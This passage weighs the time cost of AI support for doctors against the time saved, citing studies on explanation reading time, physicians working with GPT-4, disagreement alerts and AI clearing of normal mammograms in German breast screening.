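Requiring doctors to record an opinion, read an explanation and respond to alerts could use up the time that many of them expect AI to save, and some might stop using it.

Explanations add reading time. In *Fool Me Once?*, participants spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. For a doctor reading 200 X-rays, the extra 7.1 seconds for both would add up to about 24 minutes. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small pilot study, participants also took longer to read chest X-rays when the computer's marks were shown during reading.

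Language models can also slow doctors down. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered before seeing the AI and 631 seconds when they saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

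Alerts that appear only on disagreement take up much less of doctors' time. In the German screening study, the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with an alert and 30 seconds for those that the AI had put in neither category. But radiologists saw alerts on only 0.9% of examinations, so the extra 69 seconds averages out to roughly 0.6 seconds per examination. In the imaginary hospital, 32 alerts at an extra minute each would add about two seconds per X-ray. Recording a first opinion adds little time if the doctor has to write a report anyway.

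Such a design is cheap, but it doesn't save much time, because the doctor still reads every image. Radiologists in the German study spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the AI had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the rest. The AI had picked out the easier images, so that gap doesn't measure time saved.

Savings would be larger if radiologists did not read every image. Eisemann and colleagues calculated from past data what would have happened if the AI had cleared every mammogram it labelled normal, 56.7% of the total, without a radiologist. Screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI, and called back 15% fewer women. But it would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among the mammograms labelled normal. In the study itself, every woman's mammogram was read by a radiologist. Savings on this scale would require letting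 the AI decide alone in some cases, which most of the surveyed doctors oppose.
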